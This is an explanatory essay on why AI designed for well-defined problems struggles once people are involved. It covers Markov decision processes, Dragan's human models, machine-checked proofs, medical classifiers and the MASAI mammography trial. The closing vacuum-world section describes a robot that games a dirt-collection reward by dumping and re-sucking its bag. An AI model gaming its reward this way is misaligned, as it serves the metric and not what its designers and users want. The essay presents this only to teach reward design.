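# Why AI built for well-defined problems falls short at helping people

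## What a well-defined problem is in AI, and what changes when people are involved

Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually begin by specifying the situations the system can be in, the actions it can take, and a number that measures how well it is doing. They then search for the behaviour that makes this number as large as possible. When they fix all of these elements before the system starts, the task is a well-defined problem. Examples include playing chess and finding the shortest route across an empty warehouse.

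Much of what people want from AI is help, which fits this definition badly. People react to the system that is helping them. They hold the goal in their own heads, often describe it poorly, and may be changed by the help. From this, the roboticist Anca Dragan, of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) that robots that work around people need models of people as well as the models of physics they already plan with. Whether she is right depends on exactly what goes wrong when a person is involved, which is easiest to see in a case small enough to work by hand.

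### A robot in an empty corridor

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 1 with a parcel for the office at cell 5. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, which here is the robot's cell number. The *actions* are to roll one cell left or one cell right. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and it can involve chance. Because the robot's wheels sometimes slip, a move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The *reward* is the number the system is built to maximise, here 1 on reaching cell 5, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is a rule, good or bad, that gives an action for each state, such as "always roll right".

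The lecture notes *10. Markov Decision Process* bundle the states, actions, transitions and rewards into a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$, the Markov decision process of their title. What the robot should do is then a matter of arithmetic. The tutorial *MDPs and the Bellman Equation Intuitively Explained* gives the objective in its usual form:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

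$R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less than early ones. The sum adds up the discounted rewards of one run, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages that sum over the runs that chance could produce under policy $\pi$, and $\arg\max$ picks the policy with the highest average.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and wheels that never slip, "always roll right" reaches the office on the fourth move. Since counting starts at $t = 0$, this run is worth $0.9^3$, or 0.73. A policy that wastes one move first is worth $0.9^4$, or 0.66, because the later reward is discounted more. If the wheels can slip, the value of "always roll right" falls to about 0.70. No other policy does better, so this one solves the problem.

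Real corridors are messier. The textbook section *1.6 Prototypical Applications* also uses a delivery robot, and lists some problems it can face: slippery floors, not knowing when a colleague called Chris will ask for coffee, pets that get in the way, and children who try to trick it. Slippery floors fit the scheme because they only change the numbers in $T$, but children trying to trick the robot are a different kind of problem.

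### The standard model

Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, calls this approach the standard model. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he sums it up as "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest". Examples include a route planner that finds the best path to a given goal and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its policy by trial and error, guided by rewards.

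Russell traces this idea to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and take the end as given, and follows it through Daniel Bernoulli's notion of utility in 1738 to the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944. AI researchers adopted it in the 1940s and 1950s because their new field needed a definition of intelligence, and "acts so as to achieve its objectives" prevailed. Similarly, control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility or profit.

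Russell nonetheless thinks the model is an unworkable foundation for further progress, because outside the laboratory people can seldom state an objective completely and correctly. A written reward that differs from what its designer wanted is called a *misspecified reward*. Russell also finds it puzzling that when AI researchers in the 1980s began to allow for uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of a system's actions, they still assumed that it knows its objective for certain.

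A robot that is unsure which of two rewards is right can remove the uncertainty from the problem by maximising their average, weighted by probability. As Russell notes, this is valid only when no further evidence about the true objective can arrive, and where people are present it nearly always can. Suppose the parcel's label is smudged, the robot is in cell 3, the offices at the two ends are equally likely to be the address, and a parcel left at the wrong door stays there. With no slipping, either end is two moves away, so guessing is worth half of 0.9, or 0.45. If someone next to the robot knows the address and asking takes one step, asking and then delivering is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The averaged problem doesn't include that option, because in it there is nothing left to find out. Russell's proposal, the assistance game, is a two-player model in which person and machine share one reward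 that only the person knows at the start.

### Proofs that a machine can check

The standard model's enormous successes have come on problems where a machine can easily check whether an answer is right. Mathematical proof is the clearest current example.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). A large library called Mathlib contains mathematics that others have already formalised. Proving a theorem in Lean is the same kind of problem as crossing the corridor. The state is whatever remains to be proved, an action is the next line of the proof, Lean computes the transition, and the reward depends on whether Lean accepts the result. Failed attempts use only computing time, because nobody has to look at them.

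Google DeepMind's AlphaProof exploited this on a large scale. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model first translated about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. AlphaProof's general training set contained 80 million problems, and Lean checked its proofs. A mistranslation does little harm here, because Lean can still check a proof of the resulting problem, even though it may not be the one intended. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generated variants and practised on them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three problems, including the hardest of the competition. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits two later systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, with solving all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition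 for undergraduates.

In 2026 the results moved from competitions to research. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, announced a large set of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the yield at 372 open problems out of about 4,000 posed, with 63% of the 372 solved in full and most of the rest solved in special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, and 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line segment pointing in every direction, and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly any program must solve certain logic puzzles. Many of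 the October papers are ordinary mathematical prose with no Lean code attached, so we can't assume that the model that wrote them was trained the way AlphaProof was. Both systems worked in a field where right answers can be clearly distinguished from wrong ones, which probably explains much of their success.

Even in formal mathematics, a person who knows what was intended has to check that the problem is stated correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog on formal mathematics, gives an example. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a, b, c$ and any $n$ of 3 or more. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean will never accept a proof of it, but it also can't flag that the author meant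 something else. Checking that a statement is the intended one can be hard. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state.

Some mathematicians think the mismatch goes deeper than faulty statements. On 11 September 2026, twenty-five Fields medallists published a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They argue that for generations, the solution of a famous problem was a certain sign of new insight, which other mathematicians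 then discussed, simplified and taught until it reached a textbook. A person needed the insight to find the proof, but a system that maximises accepted proofs can produce them without it.

*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two objections to the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, pointed out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have never fully digested, so verified machine proofs give them more results to use in the same way. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding is the point, but thought it odd to blame machines for efficiently producing what universities and journals have always rewarded. Doğan's objection seems harder to answer. If he is right, mathematicians adopted this proxy for understanding long before any machine did, and machines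 have only made the gap between the two impossible to ignore. OpenAI described its late-October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warn that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

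The people in this dispute agree that the systems solve the problem they are given, but disagree about whether that was the problem mathematicians cared about.

### A person enters the corridor

When someone comes out of an office and starts walking down the corridor, the easiest approach is to leave the problem unchanged and treat her as a moving obstacle. Dragan complained, in an essay quoted in Clark's (2017) *The Future of AI Needs To Have More People in It*, that autonomous cars treated pedestrians, other people's cars, rolling balls and windblown plastic bags all simply as moving things to avoid. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the same approach across AI, where models of a single agent have represented everyone else as part of the environment.

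The mathematics allows the designer to include the person's movements in $T$, alongside wheel slippage, with probabilities estimated from data. This works as long as people, like the weather, don't adapt to what the robot does.

Dragan instead treats the encounter as a game with two players. The state now has three parts, for the world, the robot and the human:

$$x = (x_W, x_R, x_H)$$

The robot chooses an action $u_R$, the human chooses an action $u_H$, and each has a reward:

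$$r_R(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_R) \qquad r_H(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_H)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for whatever makes one player's reward different from another's. For the person in the corridor, $\theta$ might include which office she is going to, how rushed she is, and how much she minds a robot brushing past her. Each player's reward depends on both players' actions, and neither player necessarily knows the other's $\theta$.

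Each part of this removes something the solution for the empty corridor relied on. With a person in the corridor, the situation is no longer fully visible. A sensor can detect her position but not where she means to go, which affects what happens next.

Because she acts, the transitions are no longer fixed either. The wheels slip one time in ten whatever the robot's policy is, but a person who sees the robot coming may stop, speed up or step aside. The result of "roll right" then depends on her decision, which depends on what she expects the robot to do. This is why the textbook's children do not belong on a list with slippery floors. A child who notices that a trick has stopped working will try another, so the designer's estimated probabilities go out of date because the robot used them.

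Because the person has a reward of her own, maximising a single reward no longer solves the problem. Suppose she and the robot meet head on where the corridor narrows, and each would rather go first. There are two stable outcomes, one where the robot waits and one where she waits, because in either case neither would gain by changing course alone. Maximising the robot's reward does not determine which outcome will happen.

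The robot cannot see the person's reward, so it lacks a fact it needs for planning. Dragan goes further than the game requires and argues that a robot meant to help someone does not really have access to its own reward either, because it should be optimising whatever that person wants. So the last fixed item on the designer's list, the reward, is no longer fixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), she said that agents should treat human input as observations about the objective people really have in mind.

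Dragan gives three reasons against modelling people as if they solved the game. The computation is intractable. A game between players with different rewards also has many equilibria (stable outcomes like the two above) and no rule for choosing among them. Finally, people do not make everyday decisions that way. Her group instead looked for approximations whose errors were tolerable.

The crudest human model (the part of a system that predicts what a person will do, or infers what she wants or believes) treated the person as sharing the robot's reward and carrying out her half of the robot's plan. In an online experiment, 234 people each worked with a robot avatar on travelling-salesman puzzles, in which the players must visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. In one condition the robot stuck to its original plan whatever its partner did. In another it replanned after every target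 the person reached, and the teams finished significantly faster. A robot that also predicted the person's next target, and replanned before she got there, did better again. This supports Dragan's thesis, though a bit less strongly than her slogan about models of people might suggest, because a large improvement came from watching the person and replanning, even with a human model that was plainly false.

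Another of the group's experiments shows a limit of replanning. People tend to take an object from a robot in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist an arm or change their grip to put it down. Once they have taken it badly, it is too late to replan. So the group gave the robot a model of a short-sighted partner, which it used to predict this weakness and hold the object so that the grip that felt best at the handover was also a good one for setting it down.

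### Inferring a goal from a step

To predict where someone is going, a robot has to infer her goal from her actions. The obvious assumption, that she always takes the best action available, is too brittle. If she is heading for the right-hand office and takes one stray step to the left, the robot gives that office a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

Dragan therefore assumes that people are *noisily rational*: they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Leaving out the symbols for the starting state and the robot's own actions, her model is

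$$P(u_H \mid \theta_H) \propto \exp\big(R_H(u_H; \theta_H)\big)$$

where $R_H$ is the person's total reward. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities, take the exponential of each option's reward and divide by the sum over all the options. The robot then updates its belief $b$ about the person's goal by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old belief by the probability of what it has just seen:

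$$b'(\theta_H) \propto b(\theta_H)\, P(u_H \mid \theta_H)$$

In the corridor, let a step left be worth 1 to the person if her goal is on the left and 0 if it is not, and the same for steps to the right. If her goal is on the left, the model gives a step left the probability

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} = \frac{2.718}{3.718} \approx 0.73$$

and if her goal is on the right, it gives the same step a probability of 0.27. Start from even odds. She steps left. The belief that she is going left becomes $0.5 \times 0.73$ divided by $(0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27)$, which is 73%. A second step left multiplies the odds by $e$ again, to about 7.4 to 1, or 88%. A third brings it to 95%. If she had gone left and then right, the two steps would have cancelled and the robot would be back at 50%.

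The robot uses these percentages to decide when to move. Suppose it is waiting in a doorway on the right-hand side, with a penalty of 1 for each step it waits and a penalty of 5 for rolling out into the person's path. Rolling out makes sense only if the chance that she is coming its way is below 20%. That chance is 50% at the start and 27% after she takes one step left, so the robot waits. After her second step left it is 12%, and the robot can go. A robot that treated her as a plastic bag would have had no reason to infer from her steps where she was headed.

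The calculation is only as accurate as the rewards it uses. If the designer had made a correct step worth 3 instead of 1, a single step would have raised the belief to 95%. At 0.1, the belief would have barely moved, to 52%. The right number depends on how reliably people act on their goals, which someone has to estimate because the corridor itself doesn't show it.

A worse problem is that people act for reasons other than reaching their goal. The person may have stepped left to make room for the robot, but the simplified model counts that step as evidence that she wants the left-hand office. Dragan's full formula takes the robot's actions into account, so a designer could correct for this, but only by including politeness in the person's reward.

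People also behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. Dragan compares an athlete with a coach, who simplifies and exaggerates to help the pupil. In a small simulated world with two high-reward spots, an expert goes straight to the nearer one, while a teacher visits both. A robot watching the expert has trouble inferring that the other spot is just as good. If a robot mistakes teaching for ordinary expert behaviour, or the reverse, it draws the wrong conclusion even from a clear demonstration.

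The person is also trying to work out what the robot will do. Dragan's group had a robot arm exaggerate its reach to the right when it was going for the right-hand of two bottles, and onlookers identified the target sooner. The exaggerated path is longer, and in an empty room the extra distance would be wasted, so a robot solving the well-defined problem would never take it.

### Where the argument comes from

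The idea that people have to be in the problem from the beginning predates Dragan. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist who works on dialogue and teamwork, developed formal accounts of collaboration in "Plans for Discourse" with Candace Sidner in 1990 and in a theory of collaborative plans for groups with Sarit Kraus in 1996. Looking back, Gal and Grosz write that one of the main lessons of that period was that designers must build agents for collaboration explicitly, because the abilities it requires "could not be patched on". They also contrast closed worlds, which a designer can specify, with open ones, in which an agent has only partial information about the other participants and much less control.

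The two lines of work differ in emphasis. For Grosz, collaboration in the strict sense requires everyone on the team to share an overarching goal, and her models deal with what partners believe and what they need to tell one another. A self-driving car and nearby pedestrians are not a team in this sense, although they still have to coordinate. Dragan's game covers both situations, but her robots mostly watch and infer, whereas a partner in Grosz's tradition might say something. Saying something can also distract people. Gal and Grosz give the example of a driver-assistance system that detects a traffic jam on a road the driver may or may not be planning to take. A warning could be useful, or it could be another interruption. They also conceded in 2022 that laboratory successes had not yet led to large-scale deployment, and pointed to automated call centres and to the trouble Amazon's warehouse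 workers have had with robots.

Dragan brought her version to general readers in "Putting the Human into the AI Equation", an essay in John Brockman's collection *Possible Minds* (2019). The essay that Clark quoted two years earlier already contains the strong form of the claim, that supporting people is the goal of AI and "not an after-fix". This claim is stronger than saying that robots need models of people, because it implies that a designer cannot solve the problem for the empty corridor first and add people afterwards, as Grosz had also concluded. The claim would be false if systems trained alone worked well with people after a modest adjustment.

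Dragan extends this diagnosis from robots to large pretrained models in the abstract of a talk, *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*. Developers train these models on rewards learned from human feedback. She argues that the learned rewards fail to capture what people value, partly because the training process picks up on confounding variables that are easier to learn, and partly because it misinterprets the feedback.

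## Classifying cells, a task that fits the definition

If Dragan is right that people belong in the problem from the beginning, tasks that don't involve people should be easier for AI. Deciding whether a slide of tissue contains cancer cells is such a task, at least until a doctor or nurse has to act on the answer.

Surgeons who remove a breast tumour often also remove nearby lymph nodes to check whether the cancer has spread. A laboratory slices and stains the nodes, and a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, searches the slices for tumour cells. Once a scanner has turned the slices into digital images, a *classifier* can search them. A classifier is a program that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of categories.

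### How to build a classifier

A team starts by collecting slide images and labelling each one 1 if it shows cancer and 0 if it doesn't. The team puts most of the images into a training set and holds back the rest as a test set, because a program that had only memorised its training slides would do very well on those slides but might be useless on others.

The program, nowadays usually a neural network, turns an image into a probability $p$ that the slide contains cancer. A *loss function* then measures how far off that probability is. With two categories the usual choice is

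$$L = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is the label. For a slide with cancer, $p = 0.9$ gives a loss of 0.11 and $p = 0.1$ gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. Training changes the network's internal numbers a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers the average loss.

The team picks a threshold and counts every slide that scores above it as positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of slides with cancer that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean slides that it doesn't flag. Suppose a test set has 49 slides with cancer and 80 without, and the classifier flags 45 of the slides with cancer and 4 of the clean ones. Its sensitivity is 45/49, or 92%, and its specificity is 76/80, or 95%. A lower threshold would catch more cancers and raise more false alarms. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers use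 the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In the terms of the delivery robot example, the slide is the state, the label is the action, and the reward is the loss with its sign reversed. The transitions hardly matter, because the label the classifier gives one slide doesn't affect which slide comes next. Whether a slide contains cancer is a fact before the program runs, and running the program doesn't change it. The team can count the errors, change something and run the test again without troubling anybody.

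People do supply the labels, and a classifier that learns from doctors' opinions can learn their mistakes. Developers can sometimes avoid this. The developers of Transpara, a commercial system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays), labelled more than 10,000 cancers from biopsy results, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The developers also marked places on earlier mammograms where radiologists had missed a visible cancer.

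### The CAMELYON16 contest

CAMELYON16, the contest that made the case for classifiers in pathology, ran from November 2015 to November 2016. Entrants used 270 slides to train algorithms to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The organisers tested 32 algorithms on another 129 slides, of which 49 contained cancer. Eleven pathologists read the same test slides under a time limit, and one more read them without one.

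The best algorithm reached an AUC of 0.994. The pathologists under the time limit averaged 0.810, and *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases* gives their range as 0.738 to 0.884, so even the best of them was well behind. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* reports that the pathologist with unlimited time scored 0.966, about level with the average of the top five algorithms. One pathologist is too few for a firm comparison, but much of the algorithms' advantage seems to have come from the time limit on the other pathologists. Hospital pathologists are usually short of time too, so the advantage was still real. The contest was also a little easier than hospital work, because the organisers left out slides with only isolated tumour cells.

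Google's later system, LYNA, scored 99% on the same test slides. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* adds that it worked despite air bubbles and poor staining, and that its developers also tested it on 108 slides from another laboratory with a different scanner. By these measures, the slide problem was close to solved years ago. Yet *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, a review from October 2025, still found little real-world use. It attributed this to the work of labelling images, results that other centres could not always reproduce, and systems whose reliability had been shown only on carefully selected data.

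### An eye-disease classifier in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can blind people if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and emailed the normal-looking images to a specialist in batches covering several weeks. The results usually took another week or two. Google Health had a classifier that could read such a photograph with over 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

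*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examined what happened when nurses used the system. The team visited eleven clinics over eight months, watched the screenings and interviewed the staff. The nurses hoped for things that no accuracy test would have covered. Some wanted to learn from the system, and several wanted to use it as proof because doctors dismissed their readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said).

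The first difficulty was the photographs. The developers had trained the classifier on high-quality scans and, to keep it accurate, had set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Each patient whose image was rejected was told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) describes nurses retaking and editing photographs to get them accepted, and their frustration when the system rejected images in which they could see no sign of disease. The nurses also had to upload the images to the cloud for processing, over slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two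 hours.

A test that counts only the images the classifier accepts doesn't penalize it for rejecting images. Suppose it rejects one image in five and classifies 90% of the rest correctly. It scores 90% on the test, but only 72 of every 100 patients get a correct answer. Some of the other 28 lose a day's pay to travel to an appointment they didn't need. This is a misspecified reward, in the sense used earlier. Accuracy on readable photographs was a good measure of the classifier, but the health ministry wanted patients screened.

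*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a fairly simple remedy. The team changed the protocol so that eye specialists looked at rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The system could work well, and Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was now "unstoppable".

Later results in Thailand were also good. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,940 patients in the national programme, the system was right 94.7% of the time and retina specialists 93.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Image quality remained a problem, and Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) puts the share of rejected images at 8% to 39%. Google Research says its model has now been used in over a million screenings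 across several countries.

### Radiologists with an AI reading beside them

In Thailand, the classifier mostly failed by not giving an answer. More awkwardly, it could give a competent doctor a good answer and still leave the patient no better off.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes they had only the image, and sometimes they also had the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from a classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five specialists.

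The classifier's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its output did not improve their average performance. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the classifier's, so they were not ignoring it, and only 16% of them thought it inaccurate. Most of them would have agreed with the panel more often if they had copied the classifier's answer. The clinical history, which the classifier never had, improved their readings by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the classifier lacked, and a reader who combined the two sources perfectly would have reached an AUC of 0.88.

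The average conceals gains and losses that cancel out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when its probability was somewhere in the middle. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues start from the same Bayes' rule that the robot used to guess where a person was going, written in logarithms and with two weights added:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{AI evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

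"AI evidence" is the factor by which the classifier's output should multiply the odds. A reader who weighs all the evidence correctly has $b = d = 1$. The radiologists' behaviour fitted $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, so they gave the AI much less weight than their own judgement. The researchers call this automation neglect.

Automation neglect alone would only waste some of the benefit, since a radiologist who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. The harm comes from double counting. The radiologist and the classifier look at the same X-ray, so their opinions draw on some of the same information, but the radiologists treated the classifier's opinion as independent of their own.

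Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and then the classifier reports 40%. Compared with the 10% base rate, a report of 40% multiplies the odds by six. If the report were independent evidence, she should raise her estimate to 72%. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI and, for simplicity, full weight on her own view, she ends up at 41%. But if the classifier's 40% comes entirely from the same faint shadow, it gives her no new information and she should stay at 30%. Radiologists in the data made this kind of error. When the classifier's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, where a correct calculation would have lowered them.

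Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. The participants had only a short introduction to the tool, with fifty example cases. After months of daily use, they might interpret its output better, but they might also trust it too much.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews some evidence for that second worry. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Twelve of the last forty suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, so we can't infer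 much about hospitals from the size of the drop. Still, the result seems at odds with automation neglect. Perhaps people defer more to a single definite rating after a run of correct answers than to a list of probabilities.

Sánchez also describes a trial that compared assisted doctors with the AI alone, using written cases instead of images. Fifty physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Anyone who shows a doctor an AI's answer and expects an improvement is relying on a human model in which the doctor knows when to defer, and that model was wrong in these experiments.

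### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) was based on a more realistic view of how radiologists behave. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this standard practice or a procedure built around Transpara.

Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software could also mark suspicious spots. The team switched the marks off for scores below 8 to avoid distracting readers, and had radiologists look at each image without the marks first. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If the software failed to produce a score, which happened in 0.8% of cases, radiologists read the examination in the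 ordinary way, and the woman didn't have to make an extra trip.

Radiologists saw the risk score as they read, and Lång and colleagues wanted it to influence them. The researchers expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them less likely to dismiss a real cancer. Their stated rationale was "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI".

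Among the first 80,000 women, 244 cancers were detected in the AI group. Of these, 208 were in the 7% of examinations that scored 10, and six were in the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7. Radiologists could therefore concentrate on the examinations most likely to show cancer, and the number of readings fell by 44%. In the full trial, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading.

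Finding more cancers is not automatically good, since some would never have caused trouble. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, describes this as "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 against 93. That is a 12% fall, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.41$). The trial did establish that the new procedure was not worse by more than the 20% its designers had agreed to tolerate, with about half the reading. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and specificity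 stayed at 98.5%.

These results are strong, but all the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The trial also did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Programmes elsewhere had similar results, though without randomisation. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in a German study of 463,094 women.

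Together with the chest X-ray experiment, MASAI suggests that a narrow classifier can help a great deal when people have designed the work around it. The comparison is limited because the two studies used different software, images and readers, and no group in MASAI got Transpara's scores without the rest of the procedure. Every radiologist in the AI group also saw the score while reading, which Agarwal and colleagues would seldom recommend.

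The trial also counts against the strong form of Dragan's claim, since Transpara's developers first solved the problem without people in it and Lång's team added the people afterwards. But to add them, the team needed a human model, in this case a prediction of how radiologists respond to a risk score. They could build that prediction into a fixed procedure instead of the software because every mammogram arrives in the same way and the radiologist either recalls the woman or doesn't.

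Radiologists may not keep responding to AI as they did in the trial. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could start to rely on it too much if it comes to be seen as safe. The closest evidence is a Polish colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detector, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations done without AI. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of such examinations. A different mix of patients could explain some or all of that drop. If it doesn't explain all of it, a classifier's answers do affect later cases, through the doctors who have got used to them.

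## The robot vacuum and the difficulty of writing down a goal

Unlike a pathology classifier, which leaves the tissue on the slide unchanged, a robot vacuum changes a room that people live in. Its designer has to put a number on how good every possible condition of the room is, including conditions she has never thought of.

### The vacuum world

The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook introduces the problem with a toy example called the vacuum world. It has two squares, A and B, each either clean or dirty. The robot detects which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. With two positions for the robot and two conditions for each square, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. A sensible one-line policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

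How good that policy is depends on the reward. The obvious choice is to give the robot a point for each unit of dirt it collects. Suppose each square starts with one unit of dirt, the robot starts on A, a shift lasts 13 steps, and the robot can also use a step to empty its bag onto the floor. A robot that cleans A, moves to B, cleans B and stops earns 2 points. A second robot does the same in its first three steps, then spends the other ten emptying its bag and sucking up both units again, five times over. It earns 2 + 5 × 2 = 12 points but leaves the room no cleaner than the first robot does.

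Russell and Norvig fix this by awarding one point for each clean square at each step. Under this measure, the robot that stops gets 1, 1 and 2 points in the first three steps and 2 in each of the other ten, for a total of 24. The robot that keeps emptying its bag dirties a square every time, so it gets 3 points instead of 4 in each two-step cycle and finishes with 19. In general, they advise basing the measure on what you want in the environment rather than on how you think the agent should behave.

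Designers might ignore this advice because weighing the dirt is easier than finding out how clean the floor is, as Russell and Norvig (1995) observed in *Artificial Intelligence*. Russell and Norvig predicted that a clever agent rewarded by weight would bring in a load of dirt every morning. *The Vacuum World*, teaching code hosted by the University of Washington, awards 100 points per piece of dirt and subtracts 1 per step and 1,000 if the robot fails to return home. The code counts the pieces in the robot's bag, so the robot gains nothing by emptying and refilling it, but a robot that could fetch dirt from outside would still gain points.

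Rewarding the robot for a clean floor also doesn't fully specify the goal. A robot that does a mediocre job all day and one that cleans energetically between long breaks can achieve the same average cleanliness, but the designer may well prefer one of them.

### A household moves in

If the two squares were a living room, there might be a half-finished jigsaw on the rug, a baby asleep in the next room, and an earring somebody dropped yesterday.

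If the robot's sensor registers anything lying on the floor as dirt, the robot earns a reward for sucking up the jigsaw. The designer can patch this by counting only objects smaller than a jigsaw piece, but the earring is smaller, so the robot would still suck it up. If she forbids the robot to suck up anything except dust, the earring stays out of the bag, but the brushes can still sweep it under the sofa, where nobody will find it.

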